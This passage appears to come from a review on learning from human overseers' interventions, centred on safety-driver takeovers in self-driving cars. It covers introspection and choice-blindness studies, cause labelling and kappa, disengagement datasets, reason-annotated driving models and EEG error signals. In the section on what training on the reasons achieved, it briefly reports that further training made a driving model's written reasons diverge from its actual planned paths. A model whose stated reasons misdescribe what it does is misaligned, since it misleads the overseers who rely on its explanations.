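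Each correlation was calculated from only five details, so chance could have changed it a lot. The averages also don't show whether any individual reader knew her own reasons. A later reanalysis of the data concluded that the readers had some access to their mental processes.

An older experiment by Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, is closer to the problem of spurious cues. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Those who had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown to be no help, all credited the weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

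### Reasons for choices people never made

Most of this evidence compares groups, so it rarely shows that a particular person gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

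People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13 per cent), and in at most 26 per cent when later reports of having noticed something are included. In the other trials, people explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect that Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

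A few people gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so they had kept some memory of their choice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues also report evidence from behaviour and pupil size that some people detect a swap without saying so.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which others had cited but not built on. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in people rating AI systems. Wu asked 50 online participants to compare pairs of chatbot answers, the kind of judgement that developers use to train language models. Each participant judged 20 pairs. For four of them, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one the participant had chosen and asked for a justification.

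In 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, the written justification didn't mention the switch. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then saw in its place a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised the muddled answer as "specific and accurate" and cited a detail that appeared only in that answer.

The 91 per cent overstates how many people were fooled, because anyone who noticed but didn't object counts as not detecting the swap. Nine participants who hadn't objected to any of their four swaps described the manipulation in the final questionnaire. Many choices may also have been close to guesses, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, and chance would give about 50.

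Wu also trained reward models, which score answers, on deliberately reversed labels. The models' average preference for the better answer halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong for one model and 33 per cent for another. But choice blindness by itself leaves the participant's original click correct and makes only the explanation false, so the danger is greatest for teams that train on the explanation.

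### What the replies leave standing

Ericsson and Simon distinguish voicing a thought from explaining it. This distinction supports asking "What did you notice?" but doesn't weaken the case against asking "Why did you do it?" Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have a great deal of private knowledge. They mainly doubt that people can accurately report how they get from that knowledge to a judgement.

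The psychologist Peter White proposed that people report their reasons more accurately when they remember the events involved. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no evidence for this in White's own data or in a new experiment with 51 students. Asking drivers soon after they intervene may preserve what they noticed, but they could remember the events well and still give the wrong reason.

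*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating participants' agreement with observers as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking. The second objection is fair, since two groups can agree because both are right, as they were about intelligence, but it doesn't explain why the readers were so inaccurate about the other three ratings.

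Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) give the most practical reply in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*. They repeated the photograph experiment with 30 people. After one of the three swaps, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the person relive the choice. The interviewer asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and never asked why. The person turned the photograph over only after this interview.

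| | After the long interview | After the usual question |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed as soon as they saw the photograph | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Noticed at any stage | 20 of 25 (80%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

More than half of the detections after the long interview came later, including some after the experimenters had explained the trick. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong, though Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. The study didn't include an equally long interview of another kind, so the extra time spent thinking about the choice may account for some of the benefit. Noticing the swap shows that people remembered which face they had chosen, but doesn't show that they knew what had made them choose it. That kind of memory is still useful after a takeover, because a driver who remembers a cyclist can tell the engineers about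 something the camera missed.

### How far this applies to takeovers

A takeover is a response to an event, and it usually matters more to the driver than a choice between two photographs. A driver who braked for a lorry would probably object if told it was for a cyclist. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the true cause is plausible and easy to recall, and there are few other plausible causes. A pedestrian who steps in front of the car on an empty street meets all three conditions, while a faint movement in the mirror on a crowded street meets none.

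They also suggest that people overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. Drivers often take over because the car has failed to slow down, so when they explain why, they may mention a pedestrian but not that the car didn't brake.

Training can also make reasons given afterwards less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson note that people with formal training can describe the rules they were taught, and could have done so before making any decision. A safety driver trained to intervene whenever a cyclist comes close may give that rule as the reason for a takeover that had another cause.

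Comparing a driver's reasons with observers' guesses can show how much the reasons add to what the video shows. Suppose the 200 takeovers of the invented test car happen in a simulator with planted cues, so the researchers know every cause. The driver gives a reason for each takeover, and colleagues who see only the forward camera's video guess its cause.

| True cause | Driver names it | Colleagues guess it |
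|---|---|---|
| In the camera's view | 132 of 150 (88%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Outside the camera's view | 30 of 50 (60%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

The driver is less accurate about hidden cues, but the driver's reasons are far more useful for those cues, adding 56 percentage points compared with 8 for other cues. This advantage comes mostly from the driver having seen or heard more than the camera recorded. To find out whether drivers also know their own reasons better than other people do, the researchers would have to give the colleagues recordings of everything around the car.

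### Three ways a driver's reason can go wrong

An overseer may infer the reason for an intervention from what happened after it. For example, a driver brakes, and 0.4 seconds later a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Asked a minute later why they braked, the driver says, "A pedestrian stepped out." The step can't have caused the braking, though the driver may have reacted to the way the pedestrian was standing. An analyst can catch this error by checking whether the named event began long enough before the intervention for the driver to react to it.

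Drivers may give a wrong reason because they want to justify the takeover. A driver who took over because they felt vaguely uneasy may have nothing to point to afterwards, since the takeover may have prevented the danger. If a manager will review the decision, "that pedestrian looked about to cross" is a safer answer than "I was nervous". Checking the times won't expose this, because the pedestrian really was there. The team could instead compare answers that go to a manager with answers that stay confidential. If drivers name more hazards to the manager after similar takeovers, the manager's review is probably influencing the reasons they give.

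**Forgetting.** The simulator drivers who failed to report a motorcycle had sometimes looked straight at it a few seconds earlier. A driver who takes over after glancing in the mirror can forget the glance in the same way and give a common reason for takeovers instead. Nisbett and Wilson expect reasons to become more stereotyped as time passes. A team can test for this by randomly varying how long it waits before asking drivers why they took over.

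### How to ask

The following procedure adapts the long interview to something a safety driver could do after an ordinary takeover:

1. **Ask soon.** Once the car is under control, record a short spoken answer, before the driver sees any video or talks to a colleague.
2. **Ask what the driver noticed.** "What did you see, hear or feel just before you acted?" comes first, followed by "And before that?"
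3. **Don't suggest a cause.** "Was it the cyclist?" gives the driver a reason to agree with. A menu of causes does the same. The interviewer should not know what the gaze data or the other sensors show.
4. **Accept "I do not know".** The driver should hear beforehand that this is a normal answer and that it won't count against them. A driver who never gives it in 200 takeovers is probably guessing in some of them.
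5. **Ask why last.** The log should keep this answer in a separate field, as the driver's explanation.
6. **Save the account, then show the replay.** The driver can add to the first account or disagree with it, but not overwrite it.

Full half-hour interviews for all 200 takeovers would take 100 hours, so it makes more sense to save them for cases where the driver's first account conflicts with the recordings.

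### When the replay supplies the reason

A replay of the takeover, with the driver's gaze marked on the video, can remind the driver of a forgotten glance. Like the swapped photograph, it can also suggest reasons the driver didn't have at the time. In the experiments by Johansson and colleagues and by Wu, people explained their choice with the wrong item in front of them, and many took their reasons from it. The results from Petitmengin and colleagues support asking for the driver's account before showing the replay. When the photograph stayed face down until the interview was over, people were three times as likely to object as soon as they saw it. This is only indirect evidence about replays, since a photograph doesn't show where anyone looked.

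The choice of video matters as much as the order. If the replay shows only the forward camera's view, it omits the cyclist beside the rear door, and the driver may name a pedestrian who is in view instead. The driver's account would then give a visible cue in place of the hidden one, in the cases where the engineers most need that account. The replay should include the side and rear views, and any sound.

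The replay should also stop at the intervention onset, so that the driver doesn't see how the situation turned out. It is best to leave the gaze marker off on the first viewing. A calibration error can put the marker on a parked van next to the pedestrian the driver was watching, and the driver may then explain why the van looked dangerous.

A team can measure this risk in a simulator by moving the marker to the wrong object in some replays, with the drivers' general consent beforehand and a full explanation afterwards. If drivers explain their takeovers by citing the wrongly marked object, the team should treat anything they add during a replay as a comment on the video, not a memory of the takeover.

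## Labelling causes in intervention logs

Drivers can be wrong about why they took over, and for many takeovers they give no reason. Someone else may then review the recordings and assign each takeover a category, called a cause label, such as "cyclist" or "red light". Engineers can count these labels across thousands of takeovers, but the counts depend on how the categories are defined and what the labellers could see.

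### Producing the labels

1. Define the categories. People use "cause" for what the overseer noticed, for what the learner did wrong and for the part of the learner that failed, so each of these needs its own field. When a driver brakes because the car isn't slowing for a cyclist beside it, the fields might read "cyclist, left", "did not slow down" and "no side camera". The options for what the overseer noticed should include "outside the recording" and "cannot tell".
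2. Choose the labellers. The overseer knows things that no camera recorded, but may misremember them. Other people have less reason to defend the takeover, but can only go by the recordings. A sensible compromise is to give the overseer's account to two other people, who then assign the labels.
3. Decide what they see. Like a replay for the driver, every clip should end at the intervention onset. One pair of labellers should see only the learner's recording, and another pair should see everything, including side video, sound and the overseer's account. If only the second pair finds the cyclist, the cue was probably hidden from the learner.
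4. Label twice, independently. Both members of a pair label the same trial batch without discussing it. The team measures how often they agree, rewrites any definitions that caused confusion and tests the new ones on a fresh batch.
5. Settle disputes. A third person reviews each disagreement and writes down the reason for the final label. The log should keep the original labels too, because a takeover that two careful people read differently may be a poor training example.

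### Measuring agreement

Two people who label by guesswork will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben label the 200 takeovers of the invented test car by whether the cause was in the forward camera's view:

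| | Ben: in view | Ben: out of view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: in view | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Ana: out of view | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 takeovers, so pₒ is 0.85. Ana chooses "in view" 75 per cent of the time and Ben 80 per cent, so by chance both would choose it in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of cases. Both would choose "out of view" in 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. That makes pₑ 0.65, and

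κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Raw agreement is most misleading when one label is rare. Suppose that on another route Ana and Ben agree on "in view" for 180 of 200 takeovers and on "out of view" for 2. They disagree on the other 18, and each chooses "out of view" for 9 of those. They agree 91 per cent of the time, but kappa is only 0.13. At least one of them chooses "out of view" for 20 takeovers, and they agree on only 2 of those.

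Kappa measures whether two people give the same label, not whether the label is correct. To measure how often labels are correct, a team needs takeovers with planted cues.

### Remote drivers at Vay

At the company Vay, drivers control cars from a remote station. During their training, a safety driver sits in the car and can override them, so the remote driver takes the place of the learner. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) examined 183 of these takeovers, from 14,292 kilometres driven in Las Vegas by 25 remote drivers, and sorted them afterwards from video. Some of the counts below are calculated from their percentages.

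| Category | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to respond in time to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 37.7% |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 35 | 19.1% |
| Left the lane to the left | 32 | 17.5% |
| Traffic light turned red | 14 | 7.7% |
| Left the lane to the right | 9 | 4.9% |
| Other | 24 | 13.1% |

These categories suit the study's purpose of improving the training of remote drivers. Takeovers became much rarer over a remote driver's first 400 kilometres, and the table shows which mistakes to work on. But most of the categories name the remote driver's error rather than what the safety driver noticed. When a car drifted to the left, for example, the safety driver could have reacted to the lane marking, an oncoming car or the movement of the steering wheel.

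The remote drivers' speech reveals details that the labels leave out. They had to announce what they intended to do and any changes around the car. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for 27 of the 35 late-braking takeovers. In 25 of those 27, they had already called out the stop sign or traffic light, so they had seen it but still didn't brake properly. In the other two, they were watching other road users and did not react to the sign. The label "braked too late" covers both failures, which call for different training. The safety driver had probably heard the announcement too, and may have taken over because the expected braking didn't follow. The label "sign" would not describe that cue, a mismatch between the announcement and the car's speed.

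Hans and Adamy left out takeovers that they attributed to technical faults or to other people's bad driving, so the 37.7 per cent is a share of the remote drivers' errors, not of all takeovers. They therefore had to judge causes before the classification began. They give no agreement figure for the exclusion or the classification, so we don't know whether a second team would have produced the same table. They also say that they can't tell whether each takeover was necessary.

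### Disengagement reports in California

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, which include takeovers by the safety driver. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combines 6,584 of these reports from 21 manufacturers. Each report has nine fields, including who started the disengagement, the type of road and a description of the cause in the company's own words.

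The wording in intervention logs varies so much that researchers have had to invent their own categories. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) did so for disengagements that preceded a crash, and classified 46 per cent of them as "operator precaution". That category shows that the driver was worried but doesn't identify what worried them.

*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) analyses 14,282 disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020. Three student workers marked the words that described causes and effects, and sorted the causes into nine categories, such as perception, planning, the car's driver and the environment. The researchers then trained a language model to do the marking. Test drivers started more than 80 per cent of the disengagements, but the study attributes more than 75 per cent of all disengagements to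 faults in the automation.

The workers' quality scores, which reflect how well they agreed with one another, were between 0.975 and 0.985 out of 1. These aren't kappa values, and the scores for individual labels reflect agreement on which words to mark, not on which of nine categories to choose. High agreement is also easier to reach on text than on video. It is easy to mark "planning discrepancy" as the stated cause in a sentence containing "due to planning discrepancy". The company has already decided the cause, and the labellers can't check it. Other entries, such as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", give no cause that anyone could check.

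*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that no one can identify the underlying cause of a failure from the reports, although access to the companies' logs could make this possible. It adds that some manufacturers leave out manual takeovers they consider unnecessary. This could exclude takeovers in which the driver reacted to something missing from the log, because the driver would seem to have reacted to nothing.

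### Finding a cause in the picture

Labellers who watch video have a different problem, because a city street nearly always contains something that could explain why a driver braked. Suppose 60 per cent of ordinary images show a pedestrian near the kerb or something equally plausible. By coincidence, so will about 30 of the 50 takeovers with a hidden cue in the invented test car's log. A labeller who sees only the forward camera's video, and knows that the driver took over, has good reason to label the pedestrian as the cause. If two labellers both do this every time, their kappa can be 1 even though all 30 labels are wrong.

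A team can measure this tendency by adding decoys, which are clips cut at random moments from stretches where nobody intervened. The labellers should know that the set contains decoys, but not which clips they are. If they name a cause in 30 of 50 decoys, finding a plausible object in a real takeover clip is weak evidence that the driver reacted to it.

### An automatic search for the reason

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, present software that searches the log for the reason without any human labellers. Its input is the recorded position and movement of the car and of every object that the car's sensors detected. It looks for objects that behaved in a way the driving policy had rarely met in training:

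1. A prediction model trained on the policy's past driving generates 1,000 possible positions for each object one second ahead.
2. The software fits a probability distribution to those positions and checks the object's actual position against it. A probability below 0.01 per cent marks the behaviour as unfamiliar.
3. The reason starts when an object first behaves in an unfamiliar way and ends when the driver takes over.
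4. If no object did anything unfamiliar, the software classifies the takeover as "casual" and discards it. Otherwise, the policy practises in a simulation built around the object it found. The object repeats its recorded behaviour in some episodes and reacts to the car in others, so that the policy doesn't just memorise one scene.

Zhou and colleagues studied 2,843 disengagements from Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt some of them in a simulator. In 100 of the simulated cases, a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road, and in another 100, an overtaking vehicle cut in. The policies trained on about 5 per cent of each kind. In the table, a car passes a test if it neither collides nor gets stuck.

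| Training method | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Reason starts at a random moment | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| DRARL | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

When the simulation began at the moment of the takeover, the policy barely improved, because the reason for the takeover had arisen earlier. DRARL made the car more hesitant than simple replay did. The car got stuck in the remaining 18 and 13 per cent of tests, but never did so under the policy trained by replay.

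Zhou and colleagues show examples in which the software's search found the right object, but don't report how often it did. To test the "casual" category, they took 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as a takeover without a reason. The software classified 92.5 per cent correctly. This rose to 99.7 per cent when it considered only objects within 20 metres, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so the limit could exclude a real hazard farther ahead.

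Another test in effect planted a hidden cue. The researchers put litter in the car's path that its perception system missed, and a second program that could detect the litter stood in for the human driver and stopped for it. DRARL found no reason in 568 of 600 frames (94.7 per cent), which Zhou and colleagues count as a success because the driving policy wasn't at fault. That makes sense if the only aim is to retrain the policy, but the software groups these takeovers with those in which the driver had no particular reason to act. If the same rate applied to the 50 hidden-cue takeovers in the invented log, the software would discard about 47 of them and attribute the other three to a visible object. The engineers would lose the evidence that the car needed another sensor.

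The search can also miss a failure when every object behaves normally. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing as predicted and the car fails to brake, the search finds no unfamiliar movement. "No reason found in the recorded objects" would be a more accurate label than "casual", and a person should review those takeovers before anyone deletes them.

### Reasons written by annotators

Some driving datasets contain a written reason for each action instead of a category. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes one such dataset, BDD-X, which covers 77 hours of American dashcam video. Kim and colleagues asked online workers to imagine that they were driving instructors and to describe what the driver did and, separately, why. The workers could wind the video forwards and backwards, so they could use later events to explain earlier ones. Kim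 and colleagues acknowledge that the results are observers' rationalisations, not the drivers' own explanations.

Two workers independently annotated 998 of the videos. In 165 clips, they described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.7 for overlap in wording. Pairing a reason with one from a different video that showed the same action still gave a score of 136.7, so about two-thirds of the agreement required no knowledge of the particular scene. Someone who reads only "the car stops" can guess "because the light is red", like the observers in the job applicant experiment.

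Kim and colleagues trained a model to write such reasons for a driving network's actions. Human judges rated 66.0 per cent of the reasons correct when training encouraged the model to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network, and 64.0 per cent when it didn't. The difference is five clips in a sample of 250. The driving network was already fixed when the model was trained to explain it, so the reasons couldn't have improved the driving.

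Researchers still use the dataset, and *X-Blocks* (2026) analyses 16,392 of its explanations. But *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) points out that much of the video shows ordinary driving that needs no explanation. The SAX dataset, described in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023), is closer to what an analyst of takeovers needs. It has only 9.5 hours of driving in London, but the annotators based their labels on the driver's live commentary as well as their own judgement.

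### Limiting hindsight

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model trained on written reasons and a labelling method designed to keep later events out of those reasons. The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People check or label about a tenth of the data, and AI models label the rest.

For sudden decisions, the method usually picks a moment half a second before the car changes its behaviour. The labeller first sees only the two seconds before that moment and lists anything that might matter, such as a traffic light or a slowing car. The labelling tool then shows the next six seconds. The labeller identifies the driving decision and writes a reason for it, which may refer only to items on the list, route instructions or traffic rules. A different person checks every label, and auditors review 10 to 20 per cent of them.

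This prevents a labeller from attributing the driver's braking to a pedestrian who stepped out afterwards. Hindsight can still affect which item the labeller picks. A labeller who has listed a pedestrian and a slowing car, and then sees the pedestrian step out, will probably choose the pedestrian even if the driver was reacting to the car.

If nothing on the list explains the decision, the labeller must mark the cause as "unobserved" and add a short justification. DRARL lacks this option. The option doesn't catch every cue hidden from the learner, because labellers can see a map-like view of the scene with boxes around obstacles, while the model in these experiments received video from only two forward-facing cameras. A labeller could name as the cause a vehicle beside the car that the model could not detect.

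To judge the automatic labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about them, such as whether the stated cause was present. Its answers matched those of human evaluators 92 per cent of the time. NVIDIA doesn't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If GPT-5 and the evaluators had each answered "true" to 90 per cent of the questions, chance agreement would be 82 per cent and kappa about 0.56.

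### What training on the reasons achieved

Alpamayo-R1 learns to write the reason r and then choose the action a. Given its observations o, the training loss can be written as

L = −log π(r | o) − log π(a | o, r)

The second term lets the reason influence the driving, which wasn't possible in the BDD-X experiment. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of the model that plans the car's path uses stored information from both the images and the written reason.

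NVIDIA compared models trained on the same clips with and without reasons. The error below is the average distance, over six seconds, between the path the car took and the closest of six predicted paths.

| What the model learnt to produce | Error, ordinary scenes | Error, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Names of basic actions, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Reason, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

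In difficult scenes, naming the actions gave about half of the improvement, although a name such as "gentle decelerate" contains no reason for the action. The written reasons account for at most the other half, or 6 centimetres.

In 75 simulated scenes where the model controlled the car, the car left the road in 11 per cent (±2 points) with reasons and 17 per cent (±3) without. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users, but that is a fall from 4 per cent (±3 points) to 3 per cent (±2), which could easily be chance. None of these tests included a planted spurious cue, so they don't show whether the reasons made the model less likely to rely on one.

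In a further experiment, NVIDIA trained the model more, rewarding it when its reasons matched those in the dataset, as graded by another AI model. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the planned path matched the written reason fell from 62 to 53 per cent. When the training also rewarded that match, the share rose to 85 per cent and the grade stayed at 4.5. A team that trains a learner on overseers' reasons should therefore test its actions separately, because the learner may give the right reason and still drive in a way that doesn't match it.

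## Brain and body signals of an overseer's reaction

A cause label can only be attached to a logged event. If a driver thinks something is wrong and moves a foot over the brake, but the car then slows down on its own, the log shows ordinary driving. Sensors on the scalp and body can sometimes detect such a reaction. They can also help determine when a reaction that led to a takeover occurred, but they don't show what the driver reacted to.

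### The error-related potential

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp through electrodes in a cap. The error-related potential is a short, involuntary wave in these voltages that occurs after a person perceives an error. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, it occurs when people notice their own mistakes and when they watch or use a machine that makes one.

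The timing of the brain's response to a mistake depends on the situation. In their review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) put the first negative peak about 80 milliseconds after a person's own mistake in a choice task. A larger positive wave follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response to a machine's mistake comes later. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) found a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after a device began a wrong movement and a negative peak at about 500. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* gives a range of 250 to 500 milliseconds, depending on how complex the task is.

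One response is usually too small to pick out from the brain's other activity, so researchers average many of them:

d(t) = average voltage at time t after wrong actions − average voltage at time t after correct actions

Suppose the response is 5 microvolts high and the unrelated activity has a standard deviation of 15 microvolts. Averaging over 70 wrong and 280 correct actions reduces the noise in d(t) to 15 × √(1/70 + 1/280), or about 2 microvolts, which is small enough for the response to be visible. In a recording of a single action, the noise is still 15 microvolts, three times the height of the response.

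A takeover happens only once, so an analyst can't average repeated recordings and needs a classifier that can recognise the response in a single one. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of research and concluded that this is possible. Iturrate and colleagues, for example, took the signal from eight electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after each movement. At 64 samples a second, that gave 39 values per electrode and 312 in all. Software reduced these to the most informative features, 36 on average, and learnt a weight for each from movements already known to be right or wrong. The classifier then added up the weighted features and classified the movement as an error if the total exceeded a threshold.

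Each participant wore a cap with 16 electrodes. To calibrate the classifier, they watched about 350 movements, a fifth of them deliberately wrong, which took 25 minutes on average and 45 at most. Because the eyes produce their own voltages, participants also had to save blinks and eye movements for rest periods as far as possible, which a safety driver can't do. A driver also often glances at a mirror before a takeover, so a classifier calibrated on takeovers could learn to detect the glance instead of the brain's response. Iturrate and colleagues checked for a similar problem by testing whether their classifier could identify which way the device had moved. It couldn't, which suggests that it wasn't relying on eye movements that followed the device.

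### Teaching and correcting robots

The 12 people in this experiment watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm move towards a target that only they knew. Each device started with random moves. After each move, it received a reward of −1 if the classifier detected an error and +1 if it didn't. The classifier was right 72.5 to 74.3 per cent of the time, depending on the device, compared with 54 to 56 per cent by chance. Despite the classifier's mistakes, the devices reached 12 to 13 targets in 100 moves, compared with about two for random movement.

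The target was hidden from the device, which could learn about it only through the person's reactions. The device could work out where the target was because it stayed in the same place for 100 moves and each move brought new feedback. Repetition also cancels out many of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time for both kinds of move, a wrong move scores −0.6 on average and a right move +0.6, and the difference becomes clear after a few repeats. A car can't get repeated feedback like this about a cyclist beside the rear door who is there for one takeover and gone by the next.

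The robots also learnt to reach targets to the left and right, although the calibration had used only targets above and below. The classifier was therefore detecting that a move was wrong, whatever its direction. The signal is easy to reuse in new tasks for this reason, but an error-related potential also looks much the same whether the driver saw a cyclist or a pedestrian.

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, used error-related potentials to correct a robot immediately. A light showed the person which of two objects the robot should choose. The robot moved its arm sideways towards one of them, and a switch under the arm recorded when the movement started. If a classifier found an error-related potential in the next 800 milliseconds of EEG, the robot switched to the other object, but it didn't learn from the correction.

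Twelve people took part, but the results for live control come from only four. When the researchers reanalysed those four people's sessions, the classifier was right 64 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent by chance. The brain's response was about twice as large when a classifier mistake made the robot disobey the person. Most often, a robot that had chosen correctly switched to the wrong object. A classifier trained on these second responses was right 87 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent by chance. The stronger response may depend on the person being actively involved. A safety driver who has watched a car drive well for hours is less involved, and Achanccaray and colleagues describe experiments in which boredom and high mental workload each weakened the response.

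Later studies have used the signal to train robots on harder tasks. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, calculated a reward as 1 minus the estimated probability of an error-related potential, and combined it with rewards from the task. A simulated arm had to move a can past obstacles. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with the brain signal, compared with none when it was only rewarded for success and penalised for collisions, and 54 per cent when it was given a more detailed reward designed by hand.

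However, the EEG came from 12 people who had watched a robot in another experiment, and nobody watched this arm. Something other than their judgement must therefore have determined which of the arm's movements counted as errors. The result shows that a signal this noisy can train a robot, but not that people would have reacted to this arm's mistakes. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning, on an arm with seven joints, though success depended on how heavily the reward weighted the brain signal.

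### Measuring blood flow instead

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. Movement disrupts fNIRS less than it disrupts EEG, but the fNIRS signal lags by five to seven seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 70 to 97 metres in that time.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people wore the headband while they watched or controlled a simulated robot and two simple games. Classifiers distinguished good performance from bad with an average F1 score of 0.67, where chance was 0.50. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections. Scores were between 0.44 and 0.54 for people whose data was not used in training, so the classifiers would need calibration for each new overseer.

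In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. The arm learnt faster when the brain signal adjusted its estimates of each action's value, but adding the signal to the reward made almost no difference. The training labels recorded how close each action was to the best one, so a good movement would be labelled good even if the overseer disliked it.

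### Brain signals in drivers

In 2011, Haufe and colleagues tested whether brain and muscle signals could reveal emergency braking before the pedal moved. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes how 18 people drove a simulator at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres behind another car. The car in front braked hard at random intervals of 20 to 40 seconds. The drivers wore 64 scalp electrodes and muscle sensors on the right leg.

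*Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* reports that a detector using both brain and leg-muscle signals recognised emergency braking 130 milliseconds earlier than one using only the pedals. At 100 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres in that time. *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* attributes the gain to EEG, but the leg muscles may have contributed much of it. The same paper also reports similar results from a later experiment on a closed test road.

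Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, claim to detect the intention to brake much earlier, about 600 milliseconds before braking, with 91 per cent accuracy in ten people. They trained their system on data from just after the emergency began, so it may partly have detected that the driver had noticed the emergency, before any intention to brake. That would be just as useful to an analyst. Hernández, Martinez Mozos and colleagues (2018), in *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions*, report that they could also detect the intention to brake in drivers who were stressed, tired or busy with extra work.

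Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, trained a driving policy on drivers' brain responses. They recorded the P3, a brain wave that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after something surprising, even if nobody has made an error. The 20 people they recorded were each in a car following another that braked without warning. A network then learnt to predict from the images alone, with 82 per cent accuracy, whether the wave would be large. The policy lost reward in situations where the network predicted a large wave.

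In the braking test, this policy's average driving score was 79 ± 31 out of 100, compared with 66 ± 39 for a policy trained on people's preferences between video clips and 16 for the same learning method without the brain-based reward. The lead over the preference method is uncertain because the spreads are wide and each figure comes from five training runs. The study also didn't include a reward network trained on scrambled brain data, which would have shown how much the EEG itself contributed.

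Like predicted gaze, the predicted wave can't reveal a hidden cue, because the network predicts it from the learner's own images. Zhuang and colleagues note that EEG can detect covert attention, but their experiment didn't test this because they discarded trials in which the driver wasn't looking at the car ahead.

### Why most detections can be false

Suppose a classifier detects 80 per cent of errors (its sensitivity) and stays silent after 80 per cent of correct actions (its specificity). If the learner makes an error on 5 per cent of steps, 1,000 steps contain 50 errors and 950 correct actions. The classifier detects 40 of the errors and raises 190 false alarms, so

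P(error | detection) = 40 / (40 + 190) = 0.17

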